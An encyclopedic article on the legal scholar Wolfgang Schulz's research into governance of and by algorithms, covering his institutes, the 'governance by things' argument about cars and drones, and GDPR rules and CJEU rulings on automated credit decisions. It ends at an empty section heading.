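# Wolfgang Schulz on the governance of and by algorithms

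## Wolfgang Schulz, the Hans-Bredow-Institut and the UNESCO Chair

Wolfgang Schulz is a German scholar of media and public law. He directs the Leibniz Institute for Media Research | Hans-Bredow-Institut in Hamburg, holds a professorship at the University of Hamburg, and is a research director of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. Much of his writing since the mid-2010s is about software that steers what people do and how the law can respond to it.

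Researchers have a term for each of these two sides. Governance by algorithms means steering people's behaviour through software, whoever wrote it and for whatever purpose. Governance of algorithms means the rules, institutions and checks that steer how companies and authorities build and use the software. A social network that ranks the posts in its feed is an example of governance by algorithms, because the ranking determines which posts a user sees first and which ones hardly anybody sees, and so affects what people read and, after a while, what they bother to write. A law that makes the company disclose how the ranking works is an example of governance of algorithms.

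Other scholars have also shaped this vocabulary. Musiani (2013), in *Governance by algorithms*, examined how algorithms are "artefacts of governance". Just and Latzer (2016), in *Governance by Algorithms*, explicitly contrasted "by" with "of", and cited their 2015 article with Florian Saurwein. By 2020 an encyclopedia entry had both prepositions in its title, *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet*, and Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, used the close variant "regulation of and through algorithms". It is uncertain who first paired the two prepositions. Schulz has his own variant with three prepositions. HIIG's *Wolfgang Schulz, Prof. Dr* lists his 2019 talk in Hong Kong on deciding "about, by, and together with" algorithmic decision-making systems. "Together with" covers the common case in which a program makes a recommendation and a person approves it.

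Schulz has been somewhat sceptical of disclosure, the remedy in the example. In 2015 and 2016 he and his colleague Kevin Dankert wrote an expert report on search engines and social networks for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. According to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's annual report (2016), they thought it impossible to find objective criteria for the abuse of communicative power, saw limited use in the idea of "search engine neutrality", and doubted that publishing algorithms in full would achieve much. They proposed a lighter measure, in which companies would bind themselves by declaring that they program mainly in their users' interest.

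### Career and method

Schulz studied law and journalism in Hamburg and has taught the law faculty's special subject on information and communication since 1997. In July 2009 he completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a full professorship, in public law, media law and legal philosophy. He took up the professorship in November 2011. The university and the Hans-Bredow-Institut fill the post jointly, and it focuses on research at the institute. Schulz has been on the institute's board of directors since 2001 and now chairs it. He took up the directorship in Berlin in February 2012. These dates come from his Hans-Bredow-Institut staff profile, *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Schulz*, last updated in September 2026.

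Schulz uses functional comparison, a method from comparative law. He starts from a problem, such as unlawful posts on a platform, and compares the instruments that different countries use against it, even when those instruments differ greatly in form. He often works with communication scientists and computer scientists. He also advises lawmakers. He was a member of the German parliament's commission of inquiry on the internet and digital society from 2010 to 2013, and has chaired a Council of Europe expert committee on internet intermediaries.

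### Two institutes

The University of Hamburg and Nordwestdeutscher Rundfunk, then the public broadcaster in north-western Germany, founded the Hans-Bredow-Institut in 1950 as an independent foundation for media research. It studies public communication through media, whatever the technical platform. It does research in both communication science and law, and its lawyers study how rules come about and take effect as well as what the statutes say.

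The institute has always had close ties to the industry and the authorities it studies. In the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Forschungsbericht 2013/2014* (2014), Schulz and his co-director Uwe Hasebrink thanked its institutional funders at the time: the city of Hamburg, the public broadcaster ZDF, NDR Media GmbH, a Hamburg media foundation and the regional media authorities, which supervise private broadcasting. This funding is relevant when the institute recommends how to regulate media, though it hardly settles whether a recommendation is sound. In 2016 the institute prepared an application to the Leibniz Association, a publicly funded group of research institutes, to make its finances more stable, and it now carries the Leibniz name.

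Humboldt University, the Berlin University of the Arts and the WZB, a Berlin social science centre, founded the much younger HIIG in 2011, with the Hans-Bredow-Institut as an integrated partner from the start, according to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. HIIG's field is wider than media, and its *Research Report 2018* describes the aim as a better understanding of how digitalisation changes all spheres of life. Two projects in HIIG's *New technologies and future of law* relate directly to Schulz's work. One is a research network on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online platforms. The other, "Human in the Loop?", investigates what difference a person makes in an automated decision process.

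Schulz's publications divide roughly along the same line. The Hans-Bredow-Institut published a 2019 collection of expert opinions on the NetzDG, Germany's law against hate speech and other criminal content on large social networks. It also published Matthias Kettemann and Schulz's 2020 pilot study of how Facebook makes its rules and their 2023 volume on social media councils. HIIG published Schulz's 2018 paper on the NetzDG and, in 2022, a primer by thirteen authors on explaining automated decisions. Others appeared elsewhere. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, commissioned Schulz and Stephan Dreyer's analysis of data protection law and automated decisions. The paper on human involvement in consumer credit, which Schulz wrote with six colleagues, appeared at a computing conference in 2025.

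In 2016, Schulz and Dankert published an article on "governance by things" in Internet Policy Review, the HIIG journal in which Musiani had written about governance by algorithms three years earlier. But the journal's author page for Schulz, *Prof Dr Wolfgang Schulz*, lists Hamburg as his institution.

### The UNESCO Chair on Freedom of Communication and Information

UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, has run a programme of university chairs since 1992 to promote international cooperation between universities. According to *Gemeinsam für den Wandel*, a Deutsche UNESCO-Kommission brochure on the German chairs from about 2023, there are more than 900 worldwide and 16 in Germany. A chair need not be a new post, and the one in Hamburg, which Schulz heads, rests on a research cooperation agreement between the university and the Hans-Bredow-Institut.

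Sources differ on when the Chair began. *Germany, Hamburg*, an entry in the directory of Orbicom, a network of UNESCO chairs in communication, gives a registration number that begins with 2013 and dates the first exchanges to October of that year. The Deutsche UNESCO-Kommission lists Schulz as holder since 2014. Perhaps the agreement came first and the formal appointment a few months later, but neither body explains the gap. Orbicom also lists Hasebrink as a chair holder alongside Schulz, and Kristina Hein as managing director. Hein took up the same job at the Hans-Bredow-Institut in 2016, so the Chair seems to have little or no administration of its own.

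The Chair's mandate is mainly to turn the Hans-Bredow-Institut's existing partnerships in the Asia-Pacific region into a closer network through research workshops, support for young researchers and the transfer of knowledge to emerging and developing countries. Orbicom names the National Law University in Delhi, the law faculty of the University of Haifa and the Bangkok office of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung as supporters. The Deutsche UNESCO-Kommission's list, which is not exhaustive, includes the Delhi and Haifa partners and the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade in Rio de Janeiro, but not the Bangkok office. The network therefore now extends beyond the Asia-Pacific region, although the Commission still gives that region as the focus of the Chair's international research. The Commission also lists three themes: free expression as an individual right, participation in knowledge societies,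 and diversity of opinion in media and culture.

The activities clearly held under the Chair's name are meetings and teaching. Students and researchers from Hamburg, Delhi and Haifa have met since 2013 to discuss information law from the perspectives of their different legal cultures. With the German UNESCO Commission, the Chair organised a Berlin workshop for thirty representatives of governments, companies, civil society and universities on how to handle online content that violates freedom of speech. The OSCE's notice of the workshop, *International Workshop on Freedom of Expression on the Internet*, is undated, but it lists Dunja Mijatović as the OSCE's media freedom representative, a post she left in 2017. A summer school in Delhi on human rights in cybersecurity followed in March 2018, with partners from Delhi and Rio.

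At another Delhi summer school, in April 2024, students from India, Brazil and Germany spent a week comparing the DSA with Brazil's internet law, the Marco Civil, and India's plans for a Digital India Act. HIIG's *Platform Regulation and Democracies* says the aim was to teach them to design rules "instead of 'only' applying them". The school applied Schulz's comparative method to teaching. The Chair was one of several organisers, and Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation, paid for the week through HIIG's research network on the DSA. The Hans-Bredow-Institut's notice, also titled *Platform Regulation and Democracies*, mentions the Chair only in brackets after the law faculty.

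The mandate promised academic publications documenting the Chair's work, but the Deutsche UNESCO-Kommission names none that belongs to the Chair alone. Its portrait of the Chair describes research from the two institutes instead. For example, it credits the Chair with following the NetzDG from the draft to the 2021 reform, but in the same passage Schulz says that the Hans-Bredow-Institut does the continuing research on such questions. It also credits the Chair with "Ethics of Digitalisation", an international project under the patronage of the German president, but according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, HIIG coordinated that project. Schulz's profile at the Hans-Bredow-Institut does not mention the Chair, while the University of Hamburg law faculty's page, *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Schulz*, lists it directly under his professorship. The Chair is probably best understood as a name under which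 the faculty and the institutes run exchanges with partners abroad.

Schulz has done other work for UNESCO. In 2016 he and the Dutch legal scholar Joris van Hoboken edited a study on human rights and encryption for UNESCO's series on internet freedom. A few years later the German UNESCO Commission asked for an assessment of Germany against UNESCO's Internet Universality Indicators, which measure a country's internet by human rights, openness, accessibility, and the participation of many kinds of actors in decisions. A team at the Hans-Bredow-Institut carried it out, and Schulz presented it at a UNESCO event in November 2020. The assessment was positive on the whole, with gaps for politicians to close.

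The assessor had close ties to the client. Schulz has chaired the Commission's expert committee on communication and information, which comes with a seat on the Commission's board. The Hans-Bredow-Institut lists the post as current, while HIIG lists it as past. The assessment was therefore closer to a stocktaking within the German UNESCO network than to an outside audit.

### "Code is law" and the four factors

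Most of Schulz's work on algorithms builds on an idea from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in the late 1990s that "code is law". Lessig meant that the design of the internet's hardware and software regulates behaviour as effectively as a statute does, because it determines what users can do.

The idea became part of a research programme in Hamburg, where the Hans-Bredow-Institut set out in 2014 to study four factors that shape what people do online: state law, contracts, social norms and code. Lessig's list includes markets instead of contracts. The change makes sense for platforms, since so many of their rules for users are in the terms of use. The lawyers in the programme were to treat state law as one factor among others, and to ask how the four interact, who has the means to set and enforce rules, and whether power shifts as a result.

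One early project, a pilot study with HIIG and the University of Haifa, applied the four factors to how people manage their privacy on Facebook. Suppose a user wants to keep holiday photos from an employer. Data protection law limits what Facebook may do with the pictures. The terms of use, a contract, set out what the user may upload. Friends share a social norm against passing such photos on. The settings menu may or may not have an option to exclude a particular person.

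The first three factors concern what people should do, while code determines what they can do. A friend can ignore the norm and forward the photo, and the company can break the law and risk losing in court. But if the programmers left out an option, no user can choose it, however good the reason. A rule in code takes effect at once, without a police officer or a judge, and has only the exceptions that somebody thought of beforehand.

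The contrast is less sharp in practice. Skilled users can get around software restrictions that stop other people. The factors also affect one another. A law can require a privacy setting, for example, and a contract can forbid users to tamper with the program. Code is also difficult to read as a set of rules, because outsiders usually see only what a program does, whereas a statute has a published text and often published reasons. The Hans-Bredow-Institut conceded in 2014 that researchers would need new methods to interpret the normative side of code. Its questions were still about online communication then, but two years later Schulz and Dankert asked them about physical objects.

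## Smart cars, drones and homes: the "governance by things" argument

The term "internet of things" loosely refers to everyday objects that have sensors, software and a network connection. Schulz and Dankert (2016), in *'Governance by Things' as a challenge to regulation by law*, asked what happens to law once such objects are common. A sensor lets a car or a thermostat collect information about its surroundings without anyone typing it in, and an actuator, such as a motor or a lock, turns the software's output into movement. Whoever writes the software can therefore set rules for a road or a kitchen, as a platform does for its website. They called this "governance by things". They admitted that few real examples existed in 2016, so much of the article is about the future.

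### Rules that execute themselves

The seat belt is their clearest example. Traffic law requires drivers to buckle up, and the police can fine anyone who does not, but only after the offence. Before then, the law can influence drivers only through what the authors call "psychic compulsion", meaning that drivers know the rule and the penalty but decide for themselves whether to comply. A smart car could instead keep the engine off until its sensors detect a fastened belt.

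Schulz and Dankert explain the difference using two terms from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who built on the philosopher John Searle. A regulative rule leaves people free to follow it or ignore it. A constitutive rule permits an action only when the person meets its conditions. The duty to wear a seat belt is regulative in the traffic code but becomes constitutive when built into the car. This matches Searle's usage only loosely. His constitutive rules create the activity they govern, as the rules of chess create chess, whereas people drove cars long before there were seat belts. The car adds a barrier to driving unbelted, which a driver may still get around by buckling the belt behind the seat.

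Physical barriers are not new, and Lessig already called them architecture. A village that wants to keep lorries out can put up a sign, or it can build embankments that narrow the road until only cars fit through. Schulz and Dankert discuss such cases and answer that Lessig was worried about the power of a few people in private companies, rather than technology as such. Those people can use code to change the rules for millions of users at once, watch how the users react and adjust the rules again. A company that makes networked objects can do all of this, while someone who builds an embankment can do very little of it, so a smart lock belongs with code even though it blocks a real door. This is a good answer, but it means that the new part is the control the manufacturer keeps after the sale, not the physical barrier.

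Their example of that control is Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015 after a long political fight, whereas Upwork introduced one by changing its software. In a test, it stopped some users from entering a wage below four dollars, and it also set a minimum of three dollars for everyone. The change pushed some low-skilled workers out of the market, because clients hired slightly better qualified people from other countries instead. Nobody had voted on the minimum, and Upwork had a financial interest in higher wages because it takes a percentage of them.

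### Four problems for lawmakers

Criminal law does not prescribe what a driver should do when the only choice is between hitting one person and hitting five. Courts judge such cases afterwards, and both German and American law have grounds on which someone who chose one evil over another can escape punishment. The manufacturer of an autonomous car cannot leave the question open, because the software determines what the car does in that situation. Schulz and Dankert therefore reversed the old Latin maxim "necessity has no law" to "necessity needs law". They also saw an opportunity, since people can think through in advance a decision that a human driver would make by reflex.

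They cited a 2015 survey by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, in which people tended to favour cars that minimise deaths, even if that meant sacrificing the driver. Respondents were less enthusiastic when the car was their own. They were also more willing to accept a legal duty of self-sacrifice for autonomous cars than for human drivers. The authors thought such a duty would most likely fail in Germany because of human dignity and the right to life. In a footnote, they mentioned that a manufacturer could also leave the outcome to chance, but that somebody would still have made that decision beforehand.

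Self-executing rules also skip the interpretation that takes place when a court applies a statute. A judge reads the text in view of the facts of the case and so settles a little of what it means. Over the years this adapts old laws to changes in society, and the authors count the resulting uncertainty as an advantage. Their psychological explanation is that people decide largely from tacit knowledge, which they cannot put into words, and from tacit norms, which they follow without noticing. Algorithms, according to the article, always use explicit knowledge. Nobody can translate fairness or good faith into a program until someone can spell out what it means. The authors pointed to test drives in which autonomous cars kept rigidly to the traffic rules and could not detect when it was reasonable to override one.

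The third problem concerns who is in charge at home. German courts have let the operators of forums and chatrooms shut out users who break the terms of use, borrowing from the idea of domestic authority, under which the occupier of a building may make visitors leave. Software in objects could bring this idea back to buildings but reverse the roles, so that the owner of a smart home has to follow the implicit rules of the company that programmed it. One reply is that buyers choose their authority when they choose a product. Schulz and Dankert see some merit in this. They accept that private ordering, meaning rules that private parties make and enforce, has a long history and can sometimes stand in for government decisions. But the reply only works if the market offers real alternatives, and digital markets tend to become concentrated.

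The authors also explain their doubts about publishing algorithms. Outsiders could use a search engine's code to manipulate its results, competitors could copy a car's code, and only a small minority of citizens could understand such code anyway. The authors leave the question of which kinds of transparency are useful to further research.

The last problem is that software fails. An automated credit check once rejected a mortgage refinancing for Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, although he could have paid off the house with the fees from a few speeches. A similar error in a car can kill someone. In 2015 journalists reported security gaps that let hackers control some functions of a car over the internet. People will also deliberately bypass safeguards, such as those on a "smart gun" that recognises its owner. The authors concluded that the law must still forbid misuse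 and settle who pays for accidents, and they expected more lawsuits against manufacturers.

This conclusion conflicts with their description of governance by things as self-executing "in the purest sense". If drivers can tamper with the belt sensor, the state needs a rule against tampering, and that rule again works only through the threat of a penalty.

### Second-order regulation

Schulz and Dankert propose second-order regulation, in which law sets boundaries and guidelines for the rules that manufacturers build into their products, but parliaments do not write the software. They give the example of drones, which some manufacturers had already voluntarily programmed with no-fly zones around airports. A statute could make flying legal only for drones that have loaded a map from a public source. Public authorities would then decide where the zones are, and manufacturers would work out how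 to keep their drones outside them. Landowners could even add their own preferences to the map, such as allowing only delivery drones.

The proposal covers only software that counts as a "public affair", which presumably excludes the software in a coffee machine. Whether software counts depends on the weight of the legal interests at stake. The authors name health care and autonomous driving as areas that the market should not settle alone.

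Beyond that, the article offers little detail. It leaves the limits of a public affair open to debate and does not say which body would make the final decision. It raises the question of whether law should apply to the software, the standards behind it, the algorithms or the maxims of coding, but does not answer it. It lists the possible instruments (principles, conflict-solving mechanisms, evaluation requirements) in half a sentence. The first step it recommends, bringing software engineers together with experts in law, ethics and governance, is sensible but does not commit anyone to anything.

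The authors also don't explain how second-order regulation differs from ordinary product safety law, which has long set requirements for what manufacturers build. The difference is probably in what the requirement covers. A brake standard covers how well a car stops, while a no-fly map covers where a person may go. It makes sense to ask that the second kind of requirement have the legitimacy people expect of a law.

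### Tacit knowledge after machine learning

The claim that algorithms always use explicit knowledge was already doubtful in 2016, when the authors cited an earlier argument that software could not take over driving and admitted that autonomous cars had disproved it. The claim is harder to defend now. Large parts of today's driving software are neural networks, which engineers train on recorded driving instead of writing a rule for each situation. The engineers cannot write out everything such a network has learned, which is very close to the article's own description of tacit knowledge. Language models now apply vague words such as "fair" to the facts of a case and give reasons for the result. There is no obvious reason why a car's software could not learn when a sensible driver crosses a solid line.

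The rest of the argument holds up better, because it concerns authority. Even if the car can judge correctly that crossing the line is sensible, it does not follow that its manufacturer may decide when the traffic code can be broken. When a court reinterprets a rule, both sides can argue, the judge has to give reasons, and a higher court or the legislature can correct the result, whereas a manufacturer can retrain a model and change how every car applies the rule with the next update, and the owners may never hear of it. The article's picture of law is slightly idealized, since most traffic fines never come before a judge, but a driver who objects to a fine can at least go to court.

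Machine learning also affects two of the other problems. In an emergency, a trained network may do something that no programmer decided, and there may be no line of code to inspect, so a law for emergencies has to limit what the car does. Publishing the source code would help outsiders even less than Schulz and Dankert thought, because the car's behaviour depends mostly on the numbers that training produced.

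### Cars: accident decisions and speed limits

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving covers vehicles that drive themselves in areas approved by an authority, and it includes a rule for unavoidable accidents. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes the rule as of May 2026. If harm is unavoidable, the car's software must weigh the legal interests at stake and put human life first. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the software must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

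The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) argues against a more detailed rule, relying on the findings of a federal ethics commission. It argues that a catalogue of dilemmas would always have gaps and that an abstract rule is a better framework for "programming parameters". The abstract rule is in substance second-order regulation, in which parliament sets bounds and manufacturers write the rules within them. It also partly does what the article asked for in emergencies, since the wording rules out a choice by age or sex but does not cover whether five lives outweigh one.

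The bill also dealt with cars that follow traffic rules too rigidly. If an obstacle blocks the lane on a road with a solid centre line, human drivers check for oncoming traffic and go round it. Under the bill, a car that cannot resolve the situation stops and proposes a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", a person outside the car who need not monitor it constantly. The car carries out the manoeuvre if the supervisor approves it. The same procedure could get a car past a traffic light that is stuck on red. A person therefore decides when to depart from the ordinary rule, which would fit the argument about authority. But the Bundesregierung gave other reasons: it expected that the technology would at first be unable to handle all such cases, and it needed a responsible person to comply with international road traffic treaties. The supervisor's authority is also limited, because the car must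 refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people.

The seat belt requirement, the article's model case of a self-executing rule, remained an ordinary legal duty even in driverless cars. In 2021, the German federal government saw no sign that autonomous vehicles could monitor whether passengers were wearing seat belts. The duty stayed with the passengers, and the vehicle's keeper has to take precautions so that they comply.

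The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages found that neither driverless vehicles nor cars that hand control back to a driver had reached the German market in significant numbers, so there has been little chance to see how this works on the road. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop their systems of the second kind because of high costs and weak demand. The keeper is still liable for accidents regardless of fault, and a software error is normally no excuse. It is still unclear how insurers and manufacturers then divide the cost. So the shift towards manufacturers that Schulz and Dankert thought possible has not displaced the keeper's liability.

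Speed limits are a better test, because the rules already apply to ordinary cars. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires intelligent speed assistance, which alerts drivers when they exceed the limit. The duty has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, the dates given by the Council of the European Union (2021). The system must let drivers go faster than the speed it prompts, although lawmakers could technically have required cars that never exceed the limit. Drivers can also switch the system off, but it comes back on at the next start. Some versions cut engine power at the limit, but drivers can override them by pressing the accelerator further, according to *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, a notice from ETSC, a European road safety organisation.

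The reasons for the off switch are close to the article's point about imperfect technology. They include false warnings in bad weather and temporarily conflicting road markings, according to the regulation's preamble, which Lexaris reproduces. To allow evaluation, the technical rules of the European Union (2023) also required national authorities to send the Commission regular data for two years from July 2024, including how long drivers leave the system on before they switch it off.

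The regulation's closest equivalent to the locked engine is the alcohol interlock, which keeps a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. But the European Union requires only a standard interface that makes an interlock easier to fit. It is stricter about the event data recorder, which stores speed and braking data around a collision and must be impossible to deactivate. The EU thus lets drivers opt out of devices that try to change their behaviour, but not of one that records it.

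### Drones: public maps without the barrier

The article cites DJI, the Chinese drone manufacturer, for voluntary no-fly zones. In late 2015, according to Fortune (2015), its drones compared their GPS position with a map of restricted areas and would not enter them, though users with a verified account could unlock some of these areas.

EU law now requires some drones to warn pilots about airspace limits, but not to stop at them. The European Union (2025) defines "geo-awareness" as a function that uses data from the member states to detect a potential breach of airspace limits and alert the pilot. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, specifies an interface for loading the zones and a warning. In Germany, manufacturers of drones in classes C1 to C3 have to build the function in and can download the official data from the air traffic control company DFS, as its *Interface for drone manufacturers*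 explains. Manufacturers may add geofencing, which stops the drone at the boundary, but CEN's *Aerospace series* (2026), the European technical standard, treats it as optional. Public bodies supply the airspace data and manufacturers must build drones that can use it, much as Schulz and Dankert imagined. The pilot can still cross the boundary and risk a penalty, so the rule remains regulative.

DJI has also given up most of its own barriers. It replaced its zones in several European countries from January 2024 and in the United States on 13 January 2025. The former US no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones" based on data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) (DJI, 2025). Pilots now get a warning and decide for themselves whether to fly, even near airports, power plants and the White House, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*.

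In a follow-up statement, DJI said that the old system had often held up people who were allowed to fly. A pilot could get instant approval through an automated official system but then had to wait for DJI to review a separate application and unlock the drone. This delayed rescue services as well as businesses. DJI's zones around airports also did not always match the official ones. The company said the system had always been a tool for education and never for enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that it stopped drones at the zone boundary.

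The episode supports the article's concern about private ordering better than any of its own examples. For years DJI's rule overrode public permits in practice, and then DJI withdrew the rule across a whole country with an app update. Regulators had neither required the barrier nor forbidden its removal. A second-order rule could have required DJI to keep the barrier around airports and lift it immediately for anyone with an official permit. It is uncertain whether that would have been worth the trouble. DJI reported no evidence of increased risk after the change in Europe, but gave no figures.

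## Automated decisions about people: data protection law, explanations and bank loans

Some software assesses people, for example when they apply for a bank loan. Suppose a woman on parental leave applies for 20,000 euros. The bank's program checks her account, finds a low income for the past few months and recommends a refusal, although she returns to a well-paid job in spring. Such a program is an automated decision-making (ADM) system, whether it makes the decision or only recommends one. Schulz and his co-authors have studied what the law lets such an applicant demand from the bank, and whether anyone there can correct the mistake.

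### When Article 22 applies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing (Article 22). A month before it began to apply, Dreyer and Schulz (2018) concluded in *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?*, a report for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, that this right would rarely stop anyone from using an automated decision-making (ADM) system. An English edition, *The General Data Protection Regulation and Automated Decision-making*, followed in January 2019.

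Article 22 applies only if the software uses personal data, it makes the decision without real human involvement, and the decision has a legal effect on the person or affects her to a similar degree. On Dreyer and Schulz's reading, approving a loan has a legal effect because the applicant becomes party to a contract, whereas a refusal leaves her legal position unchanged. A refusal therefore meets the last condition only if it affects her significantly, which depends on how much is at stake and how long the effect lasts. Refusing a loan of 20,000 euros would probably meet it.

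The condition that the software decides alone excludes far more cases. A bank may use a program to prepare or recommend a decision as long as an employee makes the final one and is actually able to decide against the recommendation. But people often follow a recommendation without questioning it, sometimes without noticing, and Dreyer and Schulz doubted that the article could cover all such situations.

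A fully automated decision is also lawful under three exceptions: if it is necessary for a contract, if a statute allows it, or if the customer explicitly consents. The first exception favours the bank, which drafts the contract and so can largely define what is necessary. Some lawyers consider automation necessary if both sides want a quick answer. Dreyer and Schulz disagreed, because the consent exception already covers what the customer wants. They expected automated decisions to become everyday practice either way.

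A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the applicant state her view, contest the decision and have a person review it. Dreyer and Schulz considered this review the central means of correcting a decision, provided that the reviewer has real discretion and can see which factors led to the result. The review entitles the applicant to a new decision but does not guarantee a better one. Some lawyers would limit it to unusual cases, so she would have to show that her case is unusual without knowing how the program treats the usual ones.

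### The dispute over the "logic involved"

The GDPR also requires a bank that makes automated decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", both before it collects the data and later on request. Lawyers have variously read this phrase as a duty to disclose the source code, to use only explainable systems, or to describe the methods and criteria in general terms.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR guarantees only an explanation of how a system works, not of a specific decision. They called this limited guarantee a "right to be informed" and used credit scoring as an example. Before the decision, a provider can tell an applicant what types of data the system considers and what lenders do with the score. It can explain how her own data led to her score only after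 the decision. The regulation's preamble mentions an explanation of the decision reached but is not binding, and lawmakers seem to have deliberately left the right out of the final text after an earlier draft had included it.

Dreyer and Schulz found no duty to justify a decision, but they thought that on request the bank must tell the applicant how heavily each factor weighed in her own case. Wachter and colleagues had counted the weighting of features as part of explaining a specific decision, so the two positions are further apart than they first seem. On Dreyer and Schulz's reading, the woman on parental leave would learn that her last few months of income were decisive, and not just that the program considers income, so she would know what to object to.

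The bank can invoke trade secrets to limit what it tells the applicant, and the information must be clear to an average customer, which also limits the detail it has to give. Most applicants couldn't use a mathematical formula, however precise, but a plain description is too shallow for an expert who wants to check the system. Dreyer and Schulz also doubted how much information helps in practice, because the applicant has to notice it, understand it, find it relevant and act on it, and she may have no other lender to go to.

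Schulz returned to the phrase in 2022 in *What to explain when explaining is difficult* (Asghari, Birner et al.), a thirteen-author primer combining legal, technical and design perspectives. It came out of a five-day research clinic, according to the University of Hamburg's *Newly published* (2022). The group started from the purpose of an explanation, which in their view is to enable the person to appeal. This is a good reason to think that a general description is not enough, though it does not refute the argument from the wording of the GDPR. The group understood "the logic" as "the structure and sequence of the data processing", which need not mean full disclosure of the technical workings.

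Different people need different explanations. The applicant needs to know why she got her result, while a loan officer who uses the program every day needs to know its general risks and limitations. The authors wanted a bigger role for advocacy groups, which support applicants and are more interested in the model as a whole. They also wanted users to help evaluate explanations, because people can learn nothing from an explanation even when it is technically accurate.

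Complex models are harder to explain. Developers often build a second, simpler model that approximates the first, and the primer raises the question of whether this helps people understand the decision or only justifies it. Vincent Hofmann, one of the co-authors, discussed the problem in HIIG's *Explaining AI* (2022), using the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem most important to a model's prediction. Hofmann did not think such a map would help anyone appeal a decision, since it does not show how the model works. The alternative was to document where the data came from, how people labelled them, why the developers chose the model and how they tested it.

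But Hofmann conceded that this documentation alone was unlikely to enable an appeal either. The group rejected a common technical method but had no replacement that met what they saw as the law's requirements. They left the remaining work to a design process involving users or their advocates. The problem is smaller if the bank's program follows fixed rules, because it can then report which rule led to the refusal.

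### Discrimination that one applicant cannot see

Even a perfect explanation would cover only the woman's own application. She may learn that her recent income was too low, but not whether the program turns down most people on parental leave, many of whom are women. She would need to see many decisions to find that out. This was Dreyer and Schulz's main objection to relying on the GDPR. It gives rights to individuals, so it can correct single decisions but seldom reveals discrimination against a group.

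Data protection authorities can see more, because they may enter a bank's premises and inspect its programs. They can also act on a pattern if it violates the rights of many individuals, but not if the harm is to society at large. Dreyer and Schulz suggested that the authorities could at least warn the public about such harm. The authorities could also extend the duty to carry out impact assessments, in which a company examines a system's risks beforehand, to systems that only make recommendations. This would close part of the gap in Article 22, but the assessment would still be internal.

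Other remedies would let outsiders examine the system. Independent experts could inspect the data and the code under a duty of confidentiality, which would protect trade secrets but tell the public little. Testers could also send the program large numbers of invented applications and compare the answers, without inspecting the code. Comparing applications that differed only in parental leave would directly test the woman's suspicion. The bank would have to provide an interface and somebody would have to pay for the testing, and the authors had doubts about whether the method would scale. It still seems the most promising of their proposals for finding discrimination, because it does not depend on the bank's description of its system.

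Consumer and competition law might speed up enforcement, because consumer associations and rival companies can sue a firm over data protection violations, often faster than an authority would act. But they would have trouble proving discrimination, since they too usually see only single cases. Another risk is that many banks will use the same program, so that an applicant refused by one is refused by the others. Antitrust law could do only a little to slow this concentration, because a system that a bank develops for itself is not on any market. For platforms that influence public opinion, the paper also considers diversity rules from media law. It treats most of these ideas briefly and calls for more research.

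### Two court rulings on credit scores

A German bank usually gets a credit score from Schufa, a private credit agency, in addition to using its own data. In 2018, Dreyer and Schulz assumed that Article 22 does not apply if someone other than the system's user processes the data. On that reading, the agency could argue that it only supplies a number, and the bank could argue that an employee makes the decision, which would leave the applicant without the article's protection.

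The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a bank had refused credit to a consumer because of a Schufa score, and the consumer wanted to know the logic behind the score and have the data erased. It was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22's duties therefore apply to the scoring agency as well as the lender, as Boardman pointed out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The CJEU sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether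 a German exemption permits such scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

The ruling is less clear about recommendations that a bank produces itself. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) read it broadly and concluded that a decision is still automated if an employee merely accepts the program's recommendation. This reading fits the purpose of Article 22, but the case was about a score that one company passes to another. The ruling also leaves open how much weight a lender can give a score before drawing on it "strongly".

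The court's second ruling, C-203/22 from February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. In the passage that Züger and colleagues quote, the court required an explanation that would let the customer understand which personal data went into the decision and how the company used them. A general description of the system is therefore not enough, and the court also rejected a bare formula. The ruling is much closer to Dreyer and Schulz's reading than to that of Wachter and colleagues. It also goes well beyond a 2014 judgment by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which gave people a right to know the data behind a score but not how the score was calculated.

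If a company invokes trade secrets, it must now submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. This resembles the confidential inspection that Dreyer and Schulz had proposed. But the procedure deals with one person's request for information, so it is unlikely to reveal a pattern across thousands of loans.

### Green, yellow and red

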